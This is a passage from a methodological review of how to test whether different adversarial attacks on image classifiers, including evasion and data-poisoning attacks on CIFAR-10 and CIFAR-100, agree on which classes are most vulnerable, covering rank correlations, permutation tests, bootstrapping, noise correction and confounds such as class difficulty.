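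For ten classes, rho must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. Every value in the table above is well beyond that. With six classes the threshold is 0.89, and with four, even a perfect match isn't significant, because two of the 24 possible orders are that extreme (p = 0.083). With 100 classes, a rho of 0.20 is enough.

A statistically significant correlation can still be very imprecise. If we treat the ten classes as a sample from a larger set, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.97 for the observed rho of 0.88. For an observed rho of 0.65, the interval is about 0.03 to 0.91, which ranges from almost no relationship to a very strong one.

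A non-significant correlation doesn't show that two attacks are unrelated. If the correlation across the larger set of classes were 0.5, a study of ten classes would find a significant result only a little over a quarter of the time.

The usual way to test W is to multiply it by m(n − 1) and compare the product with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five attacks, the product is 5 × 9 × 0.946 = 42.6, far above the 16.9 needed for significance. Legendre found in simulations that this test is too conservative when there are few rankings. For the mite data, for example, the product is 15.9, just short of 16.9, although the agreement is significant under the permutation test.

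A significant rho is grounds for rejecting chance, but it leaves every other explanation open, and even a coarse resemblance between two rankings can produce one. If two attacks agreed only on which four classes are the weakest, and ordered the classes within that group and within the other six at random, rho would still average 0.73, which is above the threshold for significance. All five attacks in the table do agree on the weakest four. The division of CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles could raise rho in a similar way.

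The permutation test also treats the ten classes as unrelated. Tian and colleagues found that similar classes tend to be mistaken for each other, including cat and dog, automobile and truck, and airplane and ship. If a model separates cats from dogs poorly, both classes may lose robust accuracy together. In that case, the ten classes contain less independent information than the test assumes, so the true p-value is larger than the calculated one.

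### Uncertainty from images and training

CIFAR-10 has a fixed list of classes, so for many purposes they aren't a sample from a larger set. The test images and the trained model could change if the experiment were repeated. A bootstrap estimates how much rho would vary as a result by drawing new samples from the existing data.

To bootstrap over images, a researcher draws 1,000 images with replacement from the 1,000 test images of each class, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The researcher uses the same draw for both attacks, recalculates the class scores, ranks them and computes rho, then repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the rho values form the interval. Class averages aren't enough for this calculation because it requires the outcome for each image under each attack.

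The bootstrap values will usually be lower on average than the original rho, especially when rho is close to 1. The original scores already contain some random error, and resampling adds more, which can change the order of classes with similar scores. An interval of 0.90 to 0.98 for an observed rho of 0.99 isn't necessarily a mistake, even though it excludes the observed value. Bias-corrected versions of the bootstrap are designed to adjust for this downward shift.

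Bootstrapping over training runs works the same way, except that it resamples whole models, keeping all the attack results for each model together. Three models give only ten distinct bootstrap samples, so the interval is very unreliable. A study with more runs can resample the models first and then the images for each one, so that the interval includes uncertainty from both training runs and images.

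The value of rho also depends on whether researchers average the scores over runs before computing it or compute it for each run and average the results. The first method usually gives a higher value because averaging the scores removes some of the noise. Both methods are valid, but the first measures agreement on the typical class order and the second on the order for a single trained model.

Rho and tau can both accommodate ties. For rho, tied classes share an average rank, and the ordinary correlation formula applies to the ranks. For tau, the tau-b variant reduces the denominator to account for tied pairs. Tau-b for the FGSM and PGD rankings is 0.76.

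Treating near-ties as ties is more awkward. Giving deer, dog and bird the same rank under PGD raises the correlation with the transfer-based attack from 0.88 to 0.90, but classes that are too close to separate don't always form distinct groups. Under PGD, frog (57.4%) is too close to horse (59.5%) to separate, and horse is too close to ship (63.1%), but frog is clearly below ship. It is usually better to keep the measured order and let close classes swap places across bootstrap resamples.

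### How noise lowers a correlation

Even if two attacks have the same true ranking of the classes, their measured rankings will differ because each is based on a limited number of images, so rho will be below 1. A low correlation can therefore mean that the attacks exploit different weaknesses or that the measurements were noisy.

For scores, the size of this effect follows from a simple model in which each measured score is the true score plus a random error. If the errors for the two attacks are independent of each other and of the true scores, they cancel out on average in the covariance, the part of the correlation that measures whether the scores rise and fall together. But the errors also increase the spread of each set of scores, and the correlation divides by that spread, so the measured correlation is closer to zero than the true one. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory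 of statistics* contains the same derivation. Adding images to each class reduces the bias, but adding more classes with equally noisy scores doesn't remove it.

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured scores that isn't due to error. If the reliabilities for attacks A and B are r_AA and r_BB, Spearman's correction estimates the true correlation as

corrected r = measured r / √(r_AA × r_BB)

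For example, if the measured correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected value is 0.60/√0.56 = 0.80, so much of the apparent disagreement would be noise. Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well things were measured as on the things themselves, but reported that the formula had met with much opposition.

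One way to estimate reliability is to repeat the measurement and correlate the results. Another, which Schumacker uses in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance and divide the result by the observed variance. For PGD, the class scores of Tian and colleagues have a variance of 224.3 and an average squared standard error of about 2.3 with 1,000 images per class, so their reliability is 0.99. It is 0.97 for the transfer-based attack, whose scores are closer together. For CW and the query-based attack, which the team ran on about 200 images per class, it is 0.95 and 0.94.

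With these figures, the corrected Pearson correlation between PGD and the transfer-based attack rises from 0.92 to 0.92/√(0.99 × 0.97), or about 0.94. The correction is designed for scores, so it is only approximate for rho. On this one model, a shortage of test images explains very little of the disagreement.

A new training run would add more variation, and Tian and colleagues didn't report repeated runs. But they did run PGD on three models trained with other defences, and the rankings from those models have a rho of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.87 with the ranking from the standard model. So PGD's ranking matches the transfer-based attack's ranking on the same model about as closely as it matches PGD's ranking on a differently trained model. Models that differed only in their seeds would probably agree more closely, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat 0.88 as strong evidence that the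 attacks differ.

Spearman's correction is least useful when the measurements are noisiest. Suppose the measured correlation is 0.30 and both reliabilities are estimated at 0.30. The corrected correlation is then 1.00, which would mean perfect agreement. If the true reliabilities were both 0.40, it would be 0.75, and if they were both 0.20, it would be 1.50, which is impossible for a correlation. A reliability estimated from ten classes could easily be off by 0.10.

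Corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports values above 1 for eight of 21 pairs of language-model defences, with a maximum of 1.08 and reliabilities of 0.42 to 0.65. Schumacker takes a value above 1 as a sign that the errors aren't random and advises reporting it as 1.0. But chance errors in the reliability estimates can also produce such a value, and rounding it down hides the problem. Reporting the raw value with both reliabilities and an interval is safer. Schumacker also warns against using corrected correlations in significance tests.

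The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem when comparing attacks. Both attacks usually run on the same images and model, so an unusually hard set of deer photos, or a training run that happens to learn deer badly, lowers the deer score under both. These shared errors raise the measured correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

If every class varied between training runs as much as the worst class did for Pethick and colleagues (a standard deviation of 2.5 points), under both attacks, a rough calculation gives reliabilities of about 0.96 for PGD and 0.86 for the transfer-based attack, and a corrected correlation of 1.01. This correction exaggerates the agreement because it treats the variation as independent, whereas the two attacks were run on the same trained model and their scores share much of it.

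Researchers can avoid the problem by training several models with different seeds and splitting the test images in half. They then correlate attack A's scores on one model and one half of the images with attack B's scores on a different model and the other half. They measure each attack's reliability by correlating its own scores across the same two models and halves. If the correlation between A and B is about as high as the two reliabilities, there is no evidence that their class rankings differ beyond noise.

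## Checking for agreement without a shared adversarial weakness

Noise makes two rankings look less alike than they are, but other features of a study make unrelated attacks appear to agree, or produce real agreement for a more ordinary reason than a shared adversarial weakness. Researchers can check for most of these features with data they already have. PGD and the transfer-based attack are a useful test case because their class rankings on one model trained by Tian and colleagues have a rho of 0.88, which looks like strong agreement.

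### Groups of similar classes

CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose every animal class is more vulnerable than every vehicle class under both of two attacks, but the order within each group is random for each attack. The animals take ranks 1 to 6, with a mean of 3.5, and the vehicles take ranks 7 to 10, with a mean of 8.5. The mean of all ten ranks is 5.5.

To calculate rho, we subtract 5.5 from each class's rank under each attack, multiply the two differences, add up the ten products and divide by 82.5, the largest possible sum. The expected product is (3.5 − 5.5)² = 4 for each of the six animals and (8.5 − 5.5)² = 9 for each of the four vehicles, so the expected sum is 6 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 60 and the expected rho is 60/82.5 = 0.73. That is above the 0.65 needed for significance, even though the rankings agree only that animals are weaker than vehicles.

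If two attacks agree only on which a of n classes are weakest, and the order within that group and among the other b classes is random, the expected rho is 3ab/(n² − 1). Two attacks that agree only on the weakest of ten classes therefore have an expected rho of 0.27. If they also agree on the strongest, it rises to 0.49. Attacks can always rank cat weakest and automobile strongest without agreeing at all about the other eight classes.

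A simple check is to compute rho separately for animals and vehicles. The table shows the results for two pairs of attacks, calculated from the published scores of Tian and colleagues.

| | PGD and transfer-based | PGD and query-based |
|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Six animals | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Four vehicles | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One-sided p-value, shuffling within groups | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

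The correlation between PGD and the transfer-based attack is not significant within either the animals or the vehicles. Of the 720 possible orders of the six animals, 37 match the PGD order at least as well as the transfer-based order does (p = 0.051). For the four vehicles, nine of the 24 possible orders do (p = 0.38).

The last row of the table combines the groups in a single permutation test. The test keeps the PGD ranking fixed and shuffles the other, swapping animals only with animals and vehicles only with vehicles. The 720 × 24 = 17,280 possible orders have an average rho of 0.67 instead of 0.73, because the transfer-based attack ranks one animal (frog) above one vehicle (airplane). In 662 of them, rho is at least 0.88, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04. The unrestricted test gave 0.0008, so most of the apparent evidence came from the division into animals and vehicles. The agreement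 between PGD and the query-based attack holds up much better.

A low correlation within a group doesn't show that the attacks disagree there. Under the transfer-based attack, the four vehicle classes span only 3.2 points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so noise alone could change their order.

Groups can also be finer than animals and vehicles. All five attacks rank bird, cat, deer and dog below frog and horse. Agreement on that split alone would give an expected rho of 0.69 among the six animals, close to the observed 0.77. But this grouping comes from the attack results, so it can't serve as an independent test. Groups fixed in advance are better, such as CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses of five classes each. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* averages each superclass's robust accuracy over several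 defences. Seven superclasses, all consisting of animals or people, scored below 13%, while the other 13 scored above 19%. Two attacks on CIFAR-100 could therefore agree on a great deal just by separating these seven from the rest.

The agreement between groups can still be real, but it is one pattern that needs one explanation, so counting it as ten separate agreements exaggerates the evidence.

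### Clean errors that count under every attack

Robust accuracy usually covers the whole test set, as it does in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. That makes it a product:

R_A(k) = C(k) × S_A(k)

C(k) is the clean accuracy of class k. Its survival share under attack A, S_A(k), is one minus the attack's success rate on correctly labelled images. This assumes that the attack never corrects a wrong label. Attacks A and B on the same model have different survival shares but the same C(k).

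Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log R_A = log C + log S_A, without changing the order of the classes. Suppose that clean accuracy and the two survival shares all vary independently from class to class. The logs of R_A and R_B still have log C in common, so their correlation is

V_C / √((V_C + V_A)(V_C + V_B))

where V_C, V_A and V_B are the variances across classes of log C, log S_A and log S_B. If all three are equal, the correlation is 0.5, even though the classes that survive one attack well have no tendency to survive the other. If the survival shares have only a quarter of the variance of clean accuracy, it is 0.8. If they have four times the variance, it is 0.2.

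This is why clean errors dominate rankings under weak attacks. Tian and colleagues also trained a model with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and it labelled 71.0% of unattacked cats correctly. The transfer-based attack lowered this to 68.0%, so about 96% of the correctly labelled cats kept their correct label. The model's robust error for cats was 32 points, and 29 of those were already present without the attack. Under PGD, only 41% of the correctly labelled cats kept their correct label.

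Ranking the classes by survival share removes this dependence. The order of the four classes that Xu and colleagues list stays the same. The survival shares of dogs (46%) and ships (63%) fall between those of cats and cars, so clean errors didn't create that order. But these four classes are an easy case because they had the highest and lowest clean errors under normal training. Classes in the middle of a ranking are more likely to change places.

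The share of a gap attributed to clean errors depends on the method of calculation. The robust accuracy of cars was 3.8 times that of cats, which is the ratio of their clean accuracies (1.44) times the ratio of their survival shares (2.64). On a log scale, clean accuracy accounts for 27% of the gap, compared with 59% when we subtracted error rates earlier. Subtraction gives a larger share partly because an attack can't add an error on a cat that the model already mislabels. Comparing survival shares directly avoids choosing between these methods.

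### Class difficulty

Survival shares exclude clean errors, but a hard class also contains many images that the model only just gets right. Almost any attack will succeed on those. Two attacks could therefore have similar survival shares across classes only because some classes are harder than others.

Partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains among classes of equal difficulty. If r_AB is the correlation between the attacks, and r_AD and r_BD are their correlations with difficulty D, then

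r_AB·D = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²))

For example, suppose the two attacks have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06 and the denominator is 0.36, so the partial correlation is 0.17. Most of the agreement could have been predicted from difficulty without running an attack.

The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors in the correlations with difficulty. If those correlations were 0.83 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.04, and if they were 0.75, it would be 0.31. Ten classes are too few to estimate a correlation that precisely.

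#### Evidence that difficulty matters

*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) trained five networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without any attack, and found large gaps in clean accuracy between classes. Resampling the training data according to class hardness consistently reduced the gaps.

Ahn makes the stronger claim that class disparities in adversarial training come mainly from differences in how hard the classes are to learn from clean data. On CIFAR-100, the normally trained network's clean accuracy was 39% on its worst class, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points across classes. Adversarial training with PGD lowered the worst-class accuracy to 1% and raised the standard deviation to 21.6 points. Chair, which the network learned steadily, kept nearly all of its clean accuracy under adversarial training. Fox, whose training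 accuracy fluctuated, had clean accuracy below 20% at large training budgets and robust accuracy below 5% at every budget.

The evidence for that claim is thin, because it comes from one small network and relies heavily on two contrasting classes. Measuring the correlation between clean learning and robust accuracy across all 100 classes would be a much better test. Ahn also found that one model reached over 80% robust accuracy on the foxes in its training set but 0% on those in the test set, so its problem was at least partly a failure to generalise.

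Difficulty also predicts the success of data poisoning, which works very differently from evasion. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* scores each CIFAR-10 test image by how often 100 clean networks label it correctly over 40 epochs of training. Poisoning succeeded on average 93.83% of the time for low-scoring images. For high-scoring images, average success fell to 47.28% for some choices of the attacker's target label. This compares images rather than classes, but it makes difficulty a plausible reason for poisoning and evasion to agree.

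#### Controlling for difficulty in CIFAR-10

Shah and colleagues published class scores that can serve as a rough control. The scores measure how confidently a model assigns the correct label to unattacked, computer-generated images. When the scores are averaged over 17 models, the classes from weakest to strongest are cat, dog, deer, bird, airplane, frog, ship, horse, truck and automobile.

This order correlates strongly with Tian and colleagues' PGD ranking (rho = 0.90) and their transfer-based ranking (rho = 0.89). So an attack-free score from a different set of models predicts each attack's ranking about as well as the other attack's ranking does. Controlling for this score lowers the correlation between the two attacks from 0.88 to 0.38. With ten classes, the approximate 95% interval for the lower value is −0.4 to 0.8, so the remaining agreement could be strong or absent. For PGD and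 the query-based attack, the same control lowers the correlation only from 0.99 to 0.95.

#### Why controlling for difficulty can remove too much

There is a good objection to controlling for difficulty. If difficulty makes the same classes vulnerable to both attacks, then it is the common cause we were looking for, and controlling for it would hide that cause.

Difficulty could also be an effect of the common cause. Suppose cats are vulnerable because they look like dogs. The resemblance gives an attacker a nearby wrong label and also makes the model err more often even without an attack. Controlling for difficulty would then remove some of the agreement the resemblance created. The formula gives the same number whether difficulty is the cause, an effect of the cause or a separate nuisance variable.

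The scores from Shah and colleagues have this problem. Because they are also lower bounds on the change needed to flip a label, controlling for them partly controls for adversarial weakness. The drop from 0.88 to 0.38 shows that something measurable without an attack could explain much of the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement is spurious.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, suggest that a class's difficulty has causes of its own, including which other classes are present. They adversarially trained one classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy in the first and the highest in the second, although the cat photos were the same. They also trained classifiers to separate birds from one other class at a time. Birds did worst against deer, better against horses and best against trucks. In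 a robust model, deer were also the closest of the three classes to birds, and trucks were the farthest.

Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy was related to a class's average distance from the others but not to the variance within the class. This is evidence against using Xu and colleagues' variance-based example to explain CIFAR-10. But Lee and colleagues measured the distances in adversarially trained models, so a short distance may partly be a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause.

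A defended model's clean accuracy is a poor measure of how difficult a class is, because it already reflects how attacks affect that class. In the study by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training roughly tripled the clean error for cats. Clean accuracy from a separate, normally trained model is a better measure.

#### Why it can also remove too little

Any single measure of difficulty is imperfect. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) lists earlier studies that relate class performance to the volume, curvature or intrinsic dimension of the region a class occupies in a network's representation. Another study points to differences in the classes' spectral features. Clean accuracy may capture some of these properties better than others.

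Even random error in the measure of difficulty means that controlling for it removes only part of difficulty's effect. Suppose difficulty fully explains a correlation of 0.70 between two attacks, so that the true partial correlation is 0. If the measure of difficulty has a reliability of 0.80, the calculated partial correlation will be (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.32. A researcher could easily mistake this value for evidence of a specifically adversarial weakness.

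This matters in practice for CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class. Going by Ahn's figures for the normally trained network, sampling error accounts for roughly 12% of the variance in clean accuracy across classes, so reliability is about 0.88 before counting variation between training runs. Averaging over several models removes the variation between runs but not the sampling error, because all the models are tested on the same images.

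It therefore makes sense to report the correlation with and without the control. If the two values are similar, the measured difficulty explains little of the agreement. If the controlled value is much lower, the next step is to change the suspected cause directly, because more correlations won't show what role difficulty plays.

### The same model, images or code

Tian and colleagues ran PGD and the transfer-based attack on four models with the same architecture but different defences, which gives an idea of how much a shared model inflates agreement. The two attacks' rankings have an average rho of 0.93 when both come from the same model, and 0.88 when they come from different models, averaged over the 12 possible combinations. So sharing a trained model accounts for only a small part of the agreement.

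Each attack's agreement with itself across the four models gives a useful ceiling for the agreement between attacks. The average rho is 0.90 for PGD and 0.94 for the transfer-based attack, not much higher than the 0.88 between the two attacks, so most of the disagreement on these four models comes from the models rather than the attacks. Language models need the same sort of baseline, because repeating an attack can give different results.

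However, all four models learned from the same photographs, which could still explain why their rankings are so similar. Training models on separate halves of the data would test whether quirks of particular images cause the similarity. Using a different dataset with overlapping classes, such as STL-10, would be a stronger test. STL-10 has nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with monkey in place of frog.

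Changing the architecture alone may not make two models very different. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared the internal activity of many standard image networks. Similarity scores averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 across pairs, and the early layers were the most alike. These scores can't replace a direct test, because the relation between similarity and the success of transferred attacks varied across subsets of the data.

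Testing both attacks on the same images adds little to the agreement between their scores if there are enough images. With 1,000 images per class, the chance selection of test images accounts for less than 1% of the covariance between the PGD and transfer-based scores, assuming that every image that survives PGD also survives the weaker transfer-based attack. A slow attack might limit the test to 20 images per class, and chance selection would then account for almost a third.

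Some images are hard for nearly every model, so testing more models on the same images adds less evidence than it seems to. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* ran one attack on 17 robust models. Under this attack, all 17 correctly classified 3,319 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and all 17 misclassified another 2,471. If each model had a robust accuracy of 55% and their successes were independent, we would expect fewer than one image to be classified correctly by all 17.

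Shared code is harder to detect. A bug or a poor default setting in it could affect several attacks at once. Klause and Bunzel took their attacks from a single library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of the same algorithm with different losses. Using shared code is still sensible, since established libraries have fewer bugs than new code.

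Attacks that work differently can still make the same mistake. On one defended model, PGD wrongly ranked bird as more vulnerable than deer, and so did FGSM, CW, the transfer-based attack and the query-based attack. Temperature-PGD corrected the order. The gaps for CW and the transfer-based attack were small enough to be noise, but a simple count would still have shown all five attacks agreeing on the wrong order.

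A stronger attack tuned to the particular model is the best check here. Independently rewriting one of the attacks would also catch coding errors, but it wouldn't have caught this failure.

### Reporting only the pairs that agree

Ten attacks make 45 pairs. Even if all ten rankings were unrelated, the chance that at least one pair reached a rho of 0.65 would be roughly two in three. With five attacks, which make ten pairs, the chance is about one in five. Trying several budgets or switching between robust accuracy and attack success rate creates more opportunities to find agreement by chance.

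The usual correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. For 45 pairs, the p-value must be below 0.0011. The agreement between PGD and the transfer-based attack has a p-value of 0.0016, so it would just miss that threshold if someone had picked it out of 45 pairs.

Selection also happens when a reviewer gathers examples from the literature. Papers in which cat is the most vulnerable class are easy to find, but there are exceptions. *MetaPoison* (2020) introduces a poisoning attack that slightly alters training images but keeps their correct labels. The main experiments used two pairs of classes from earlier work, dog–bird and frog–airplane. A further experiment covered all 100 combinations of the class whose training images were altered and the class of the image under attack. Frog images were the easiest to get misclassified and truck images the hardest. Frog is in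 the middle of the PGD ranking, so a reviewer who checked only whether cat came first would record a disagreement, while one who checked only whether vehicles were hard to attack might record an agreement.

The two original pairs turned out to have about average vulnerability, so choosing them had done little harm, but finding this out required testing the others. The larger experiment used only 10% of the training data to save computation, which seems worthwhile for a complete set of comparisons.

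A protocol written in advance, like the one Benz and colleagues used, prevents much of this. It should name the attacks, budgets, vulnerability measure and rank correlation. Researchers can then publish the correlation for every pair of attacks whatever the results, including pairs where an attack failed too often to produce a usable ranking.

### From classes to individual images

Two attacks can rank the classes identically and still succeed on different images. Suppose each attack succeeds on 60% of cat images. Both could succeed on the same 60%, or they could have as few as 20% of cat images in common, and the class scores would be the same either way. If the attacks succeeded independently of each other, both would succeed on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cat images.

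Pooling images from all classes can make two attacks look related even when their successes are independent within each class. Suppose both attacks succeed on 80% of cats and 20% of trucks, with independent successes within each class. With equal numbers of cats and trucks, each attack succeeds on half of all the images. Both succeed on 64% of cats and 4% of trucks, or 34% overall, compared with the 25% we'd expect if their successes were independent across all images. The correlation across images is 0.36, and all of it comes from the difference between the classes. Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to draw conclusions about individuals from this kind of group-level pattern.

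Vulnerability varies widely within a class, as the poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 airplanes showed. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found a wide spread between subgroups of the same dataset. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the poison needed ranged from just over 5% of the training set's size for one subgroup to just under 36% for another. Subgroups differed more when the classes were well separated, so a dataset that looks easy overall can still have some very vulnerable parts.

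To test whether two attacks exploit the same images, researchers can count how many images in each class both attacks cause the model to misclassify, then compare that count with the number expected by chance from the two success rates. They should leave out images that the model mislabels without an attack, since those would count as failures under both. If the overlap is no larger than expected, there is no evidence that the attacks exploit the same images, though they may still share a weakness of the class as a whole.

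Two attacks may find a class vulnerable for the same reason even if they fool the model on different images. A class might be vulnerable because it borders many other classes, and each attack might push different images across different borders. Checking whether the attacks succeed on the same images is essential only when someone claims that both exploit a property of particular images, such as an unusual background.

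### An order for the checks

The order matters because some mistakes can't be corrected after the results are in. A sensible sequence is:

1. Before running anything, fix the list of attacks, the measure of vulnerability and the class groups. Record each image's result under every attack, since several later checks need it.
2. Test each attack's strength on the model in question. There is no point in explaining an agreement that a stronger attack would overturn.
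3. Compare the attacks across different models and different halves of the test images, and compare each attack with itself in the same way. If agreement appears only on a shared model, the claim should be about that model.
4. Switch from robust accuracy to survival shares.
5. Shuffle the classes within their groups.
6. Control for class difficulty, using clean accuracy from separate, normally trained models, and report the correlation before and after. This comes late because a drop is so hard to interpret.
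7. If the claim concerns particular images, compare the attacks image by image within each class.

Ten classes are too few to apply every control at once. After controlling for both the animal–vehicle division and difficulty, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. A study that expects to need several controls would do better to start with CIFAR-100 or another dataset with many classes, and to collect enough test images for each class.

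## Comparing different kinds of attack on image classifiers

PGD and the transfer-based attack are versions of one method, so comparing attacks that have less in common is a better test of whether the same classes are vulnerable for the same reason. But there is less evidence comparing attacks that are less alike.

### Evasion attacks with different search methods

Raina and Gales measured the smallest successful perturbation for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from CIFAR-100, using three undefended networks and six attacks. They ranked the images under each attack, then computed Spearman's rho between the FGSM ranking and each of the other five. PGD and CW have already appeared in this comparison of attacks, and the other three work as follows:

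- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated steps like PGD, but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it.
- L-BFGS uses a general-purpose optimisation algorithm to look for a small change that produces a wrong label.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the output.

The table gives rho with the FGSM ranking for two of the networks. The third, a VGG network, gave similar values.

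| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNeXt | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.849 | 0.951 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| BIM | 0.866 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| CW | 0.820 | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| L-BFGS | 0.825 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| JSMA | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.912 |

The search method makes surprisingly little difference. On CIFAR-10 with ResNeXt, JSMA's results agree with FGSM's as closely as PGD's do, although PGD's method is much more similar to FGSM's. Switching from ResNeXt to DenseNet changes the CIFAR-10 correlations more than switching attacks on ResNeXt does.

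But all six attacks estimate much the same quantity, the distance from an image to the nearest region where the model outputs a different label. If the attacks work reasonably well, they should produce similar rankings whatever the reason an image is close to such a region. So the high correlations are good evidence that the measurements are sound, but weak evidence about the cause of vulnerability.

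With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.85 between attacks, only about six in ten of the images in the most vulnerable tenth under one attack would also be in the most vulnerable tenth under the other. So Raina and Gales seem to go too far when they conclude that adjusting the thresholds should be enough to make different attacks identify the same vulnerable images.

Every comparison also involves FGSM, so the agreement between, say, CW and JSMA is unknown. If attacks A and B have correlations r_A and r_B with a third attack, the lowest possible correlation between them is

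r_A × r_B − √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

For CW and JSMA on CIFAR-10 with ResNeXt, this is 0.40. The true value is probably much higher, but the published figures don't establish it.

#### Images and classes

These correlations rank images, and a high correlation across images doesn't guarantee a high correlation across classes. With classes of equal size, the correlation across all images is a weighted average:

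ρ = b × r_between + (1 − b) × r_within

Here r_between is the correlation between the two attacks' average ranks for each class, r_within is the correlation between their ranks for individual images after subtracting the class averages, and b is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between classes, assumed equal for both attacks. If b is 0.10, r_within is 0.94 and ρ is 0.85, then r_between is 0.04. The two attacks would rank the cat images by vulnerability in nearly the same order, but their average ranks for whole classes, such as cats and trucks, would be almost uncorrelated.

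That case is unlikely, because if two attacks disagree about individual images more or less at random, averaging over the roughly 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each class removes most of the disagreement. The class rankings should therefore agree better than the image rankings. The five evasion attacks of Tian and colleagues produced similar class rankings, with correlations of at least 0.87. Raina and Gales could determine whether the same holds for their own attacks by averaging their existing measurements within each class.

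They also didn't control for difficulty, which could explain some of the agreement. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's low confidence on original images identified those most vulnerable to FGSM about as well as a detector trained for that purpose. The F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, were 0.69 and 0.68.

### Patches and rotations

The six attacks all make small changes to pixel values. An attacker could instead paste a conspicuous patch over part of the image or rotate the whole image. Both change pixel values by large amounts, so the size of the smallest pixel change that makes a classifier mislabel an image may be a poor guide to whether a patch or rotation would succeed.

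None of the studies discussed here ranks classes under patches or rotations. The closest evidence is from Benz and colleagues, who found that natural corruptions such as frost usually made dog the worst class instead of cat. This is a small change, because cat and dog are both among the weakest classes under evasion attacks.

Rotation would be a particularly useful test. Photographers usually take pictures of trucks the right way up, while cats lie in all sorts of positions, so trucks might be more vulnerable to rotation than cats are. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test. If cats were still the most vulnerable, the usual explanations based on tiny pixel changes would be less convincing.

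### Poisoning

An evasion attack changes an image so that it crosses the boundary between two classes. A targeted poisoning attack changes what the model learns, so that the boundary moves and the unchanged image ends up on the other side. An image close to a boundary might be an easy target for both attacks, but that boundary isn't necessarily easy to move.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests whether images that are hard to classify are easy to poison. Its main attack, gradient matching, makes imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images and keeps their correct labels. Training on these images is meant to push the model's parameters towards values that give one chosen test image the attacker's label.

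The researchers measured difficulty by ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the score described earlier, which is the share of correct predictions from 100 clean networks over 40 epochs of training. In each class, they selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked each image with all nine wrong labels and trained eight models per attack, or 72,000 attack runs in total.

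The success rates given earlier, 93.83% for low-EPA images and 47.28% for high-EPA ones, are for airplanes, but low-EPA images were also easier to poison in the other classes. This is good evidence that difficulty matters at the extremes. However, the images came from the top and bottom 5% of each class by EPA, so the gap exaggerates how well EPA predicts success for a typical image. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. For another poisoning attack, bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26%.

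EPA didn't consistently predict attack success on TinyImageNet. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images, 84% against middle-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA images, almost the reverse of the expected order. The paper attributes this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images. The spread within each group was large, so chance may also have contributed.

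Poisoning too much of the training data hides the difference between high- and low-EPA images, as overly strong evasion attacks do. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

A further experiment gives a reason to doubt that poisoning and evasion measure the same weakness. It compared two groups of airplane images that the final clean model labelled with almost complete confidence. Poisoning towards the label "bird" succeeded on 91% of attempts against airplanes with moderately high EPA (0.92 on average), compared with 47% for those with an EPA of nearly 1. So two images can look equally secure in the finished model but differ greatly in how easy they are to poison. However, confidence is only a rough indicator of distance from a boundary, so it would be better to measure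 the smallest successful perturbation for the same images.

#### The image or the class

*MetaPoison* suggests that the particular image matters more to an attack's success than the pair of classes. The team used altered frog images to attack 20 different airplanes and found that success varied widely between airplanes. But they compared this variation with the variation between class pairs only by eye, and each class-pair result was an average over five target images, which reduces the variation between pairs.

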